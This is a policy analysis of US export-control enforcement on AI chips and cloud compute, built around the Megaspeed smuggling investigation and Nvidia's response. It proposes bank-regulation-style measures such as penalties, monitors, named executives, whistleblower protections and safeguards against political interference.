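| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Confirmed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | Confirmed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents inspect a site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Confirmed |
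| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the agents about the case | Reported |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department asks Commerce to pause its work | Reported |
| By November 2026 | The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation | Confirmed |
| December 2026 | Prosecutors charge a businessman with helping Megaspeed send chips to China | Alleged |

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the New York Times report behind the August entry. Nvidia's lawyer told the agents that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who replied that they should handle the case by the book. Some officials still worried that the contact had tainted the case.

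The joint statement confirms that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection but mentions neither the emails nor a pause. It was meant to correct inaccurate reporting but doesn't identify which reports were wrong. Prosecutors often take over a case once it looks criminal and ask other agencies to hold back. The sequence the Times described could therefore reflect a routine transfer, a company using its connections, or some of both.

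Singapore separately investigated suspected false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), Singapore police found insufficient evidence in February 2026 that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning. Megaspeed said it took export controls seriously and had cooperated with US authorities.

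On 8 December US prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to an existing smuggling case against Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the scheme served Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China and hid the real buyers behind his own companies. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department described Chang and Shao as fugitives. Megaspeed is not a defendant in the case.

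Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after admitting a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law. On 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Nvidia's compliance staff now report to the committee as well as to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress.

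Like an American bank with a correspondent account for a foreign bank, Nvidia knew its direct customer but not necessarily who was behind that customer's orders. It stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records, much as Bank of America relied on police inquiries to spot suspicious clients. A licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would have given BIS an earlier chance to ask questions, though applicants willing to lie to customs could also lie on a licence form.

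### Penalties tied to what the violator gained

Binance paid more in penalties than it earned in fees from American customers, but it may still have profited overall. Export law bases its maximum penalty on the value of the transaction, which is a better starting point than a fixed sum. BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its net profit on the sales to Huawei. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of twice the value of the equipment.

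For rented computing power, the maximum penalty would probably depend on the price of the chips. Suppose an operator rents 759 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, each chip cost $25,000, and the operator charges $2 an hour per chip and keeps 30% as profit. The operator would earn about $12 million in three years of constant use. A penalty of twice the value of the chips would be $38 million, so even without allowing for delays in punishment, the violation would be profitable if the chance of punishment were below about 32%. With one overseas inspection in several years, an operator might well expect a lower chance.

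The customer's gain is harder to include. A Chinese developer that trains a valuable model on those chips may benefit far more than the operator and can offer to pay well above the market rate. BIS could raise penalties to reflect this, but a small operator might be unable to pay, as Paxful was. Large fines therefore suit large providers, while losing access to chips is a more credible threat for small ones.

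### Limits on new chips or customers

TD's asset cap and N26's limit on new customers both lasted until a regulator accepted that the bank had fixed its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could similarly limit a foreign data centre's growth by refusing licences for more chips until the provider fixed its customer checks. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) also created a form of pre-approval that let vetted data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS could withdraw that status from a provider that failed an inspection and restore it once the provider had fixed its checks.

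Such a freeze would hurt sooner than TD's cap did, because a data centre quickly becomes uncompetitive if it cannot buy new chips. One B200, for example, has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. Unlike an asset cap, the freeze would also directly limit how much computing power the provider could supply to the wrong customers.

A ban on adding chips would be hard to impose on the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world's cloud market, and hospitals, governments and other AI companies depend on them. Banning one of them from adding chips could cause the kind of wider harm that officials feared from prosecuting HSBC. The new rule already exempts American companies from the licence requirement in the five countries. A regulator could avoid much of the harm by stopping a company only from taking on new customers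 above the computing threshold, which would leave nearly everyone else unaffected.

### A named executive

A compute rule could borrow from Britain's Senior Managers Regime by requiring every provider above the threshold to name an executive accountable for its customer checks. The executive would need authority to refuse customers and would certify each year that the checks worked. Nvidia's committee is a step in this direction, but it oversees the work at a distance, and Nvidia created it voluntarily and can dissolve it.

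The main problem with naming a responsible officer, which compliance officers at banks would recognise, is that the officer may be blamed for failures without having had the budget to prevent them. Regulators could partly address this by requiring a written record whenever another executive overruled the officer or refused a request for staff, so that prosecutors would know whom to question.

Many of the relevant executives also live outside the United States, and two of the three defendants in the Megaspeed case are fugitives. But BIS can issue a denial order without arresting anyone, and an order against an individual would make it very difficult for any company using American technology to employ that person.

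### Monitors who publish

The monitors at HSBC and Binance reported in secret. BIS has used outside monitors too. ZTE's 2018 settlement required it to accept, for up to ten years, a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS. Seagate agreed to three audits.

A monitor of computing power could publish more than a bank's monitor can, because some of the important facts are simple counts. A short annual statement could give how many chips the company bought, how many the monitor found, how many customers exceeded the threshold, and whether the company refused any request for access. None of this would reveal what customers were working on.

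Counting is harder when the company cheats. The conspirators in the Megaspeed case allegedly used dummy servers to pass US inspections after shipping the real ones to China, according to The Standard's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*. If that is true, a monitor has to switch machines on and test them, preferably without warning. The monitor also has to be independent. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips, but outsiders have little reason to trust the result when a company under investigation chooses and pays its own inspector.

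### Examiners with deadlines

The OCC was slow to act on what its examiners found at HSBC. BIS's problem is more basic, because it has no permanent examiners at cloud companies. It checks particular shipments and opens investigations when something looks wrong. It opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected in June 2025, while the company could apparently still buy chips.

A compute regulator could examine each large provider every year and set a deadline of, say, 180 days for fixing a serious fault. If the fault remained after that, the regulator would have to issue a public order or explain in writing to an inspector general why it had chosen to wait.

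Strict deadlines might lead examiners to record fewer serious faults, just as the OCC avoided citing violations that would have required an order. A smuggler could also learn of a criminal inquiry from a public order, so prosecutors would need a way to request a delay with a fixed expiry date. The examinations would require specialists whom BIS does not have. The OCC covers its costs by charging the banks it supervises, and large cloud companies could fund their examiners the same way.

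### Protection for internal investigators

Employees at a cloud provider are as well placed to notice suspicious customers as Binance's dismissed investigators were. They may see that a new company in Singapore has no website but wants a thousand chips, or that its engineers always log in from Shenzhen.

FinCEN's whistleblower rewards cover violations of the BSA and sanctions, but not of export controls as such. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would let BIS pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. A reward would not protect an employee whose company accuses them of breaching client confidentiality, as Binance did. A compute rule should state that employees may give customer records to the regulator regardless of their employment contract.

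Employers worry that rewards encourage staff to go to the government before telling their managers, which can delay a simple fix. FinCEN's proposed 120-day wait for compliance staff is a reasonable compromise, as long as employees can skip it when managers appear to be involved in the wrongdoing. Protecting staff abroad will be harder, because an American rule cannot stop a Malaysian company from dismissing someone under Malaysian law.

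### Insulation from political intervention

ZTE is the most direct warning. In April 2018 BIS activated a seven-year denial order because the company had lied about punishing employees, and within weeks ZTE announced its main operations had stopped. President Trump then wrote that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE "back into business, fast". BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and agreed to replace its board. The penalty was still severe, but other companies learned that a foreign leader could help negotiate the end of a denial order.

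Politics has also shaped the remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It appeared four days after Jensen Huang's resignation. Earlier in the year, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had opened the way for case-by-case sales of some powerful Nvidia chips to China. A provider could reasonably wonder how long the government will object to renting out chips that it sometimes allows companies to sell to China.

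No president will give up control of export policy, and there are legitimate reasons to trade a restriction for something else in a negotiation. But individual cases are different, and Congress could require officials to log every contact from a company about an open investigation, give written reasons for pausing or transferring one, and send both to an inspector general. Those records would have settled much of the argument about Megaspeed. Congressional inquiries can recover some of the same information, but usually years late and only when the other party is in power. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are already investigating Nvidia's Chinese sales and the administration's licensing of them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

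A law cannot restrict pardons, so a compute regime would be safer if it relied mainly on licences and civil orders, which pardons do not cover.

### The case for light enforcement

The usual argument against strict rules is their cost, which in banking hit small firms hardest. That argument is weaker for computing power if the threshold stays high. A customer that rents 759 H100s at $2 an hour spends about $13 million a year, so even $50,000 of checks would add less than half a per cent. Banks, by contrast, have to check millions of people who bring in a few dollars each. But the burden on computing providers would grow quickly if they had to watch all their small customers for groups that might be secretly connected.

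A more serious worry is that cloud companies might turn away legitimate customers. Just as many banks pulled back from the Mexican border after 2012, a cloud company that fears a denial order could refuse anyone with a Chinese name, investor or address, including university researchers and companies that have moved to Singapore to escape Beijing's control. A duty to report suspicious customers might also send BIS more reports than its small staff could read. Regulators could penalise providers for failing to run proper checks, but not for each customer who deceives them despite those checks.

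Fairness is another argument for going slowly at first. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and lawyers do not yet agree on when data centres count as linked. Some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects are also "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster. BIS would do better to explain the standard before punishing honest mistakes, while still pursuing anyone who forges documents or ships chips to China.

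Strict rules might drive business abroad, but an offshore provider cannot escape this rule as easily as Binance once avoided the BSA. The rule applies to American chips wherever they go, even inside foreign-made machines, and Stan reports that the government may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion. This leverage lasts only as long as customers prefer American chips, and as Chinese chips improve, providers can more easily do without BIS's approval.

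Chinese companies that cannot rent chips may also try harder to smuggle them. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in the previous year. No provider can see who uses a smuggled chip or switch it off. Light enforcement might therefore keep more of China's computing where outsiders can observe it, but only if providers know who their customers are and tell the authorities. Many would have little reason to do so if nobody checked.
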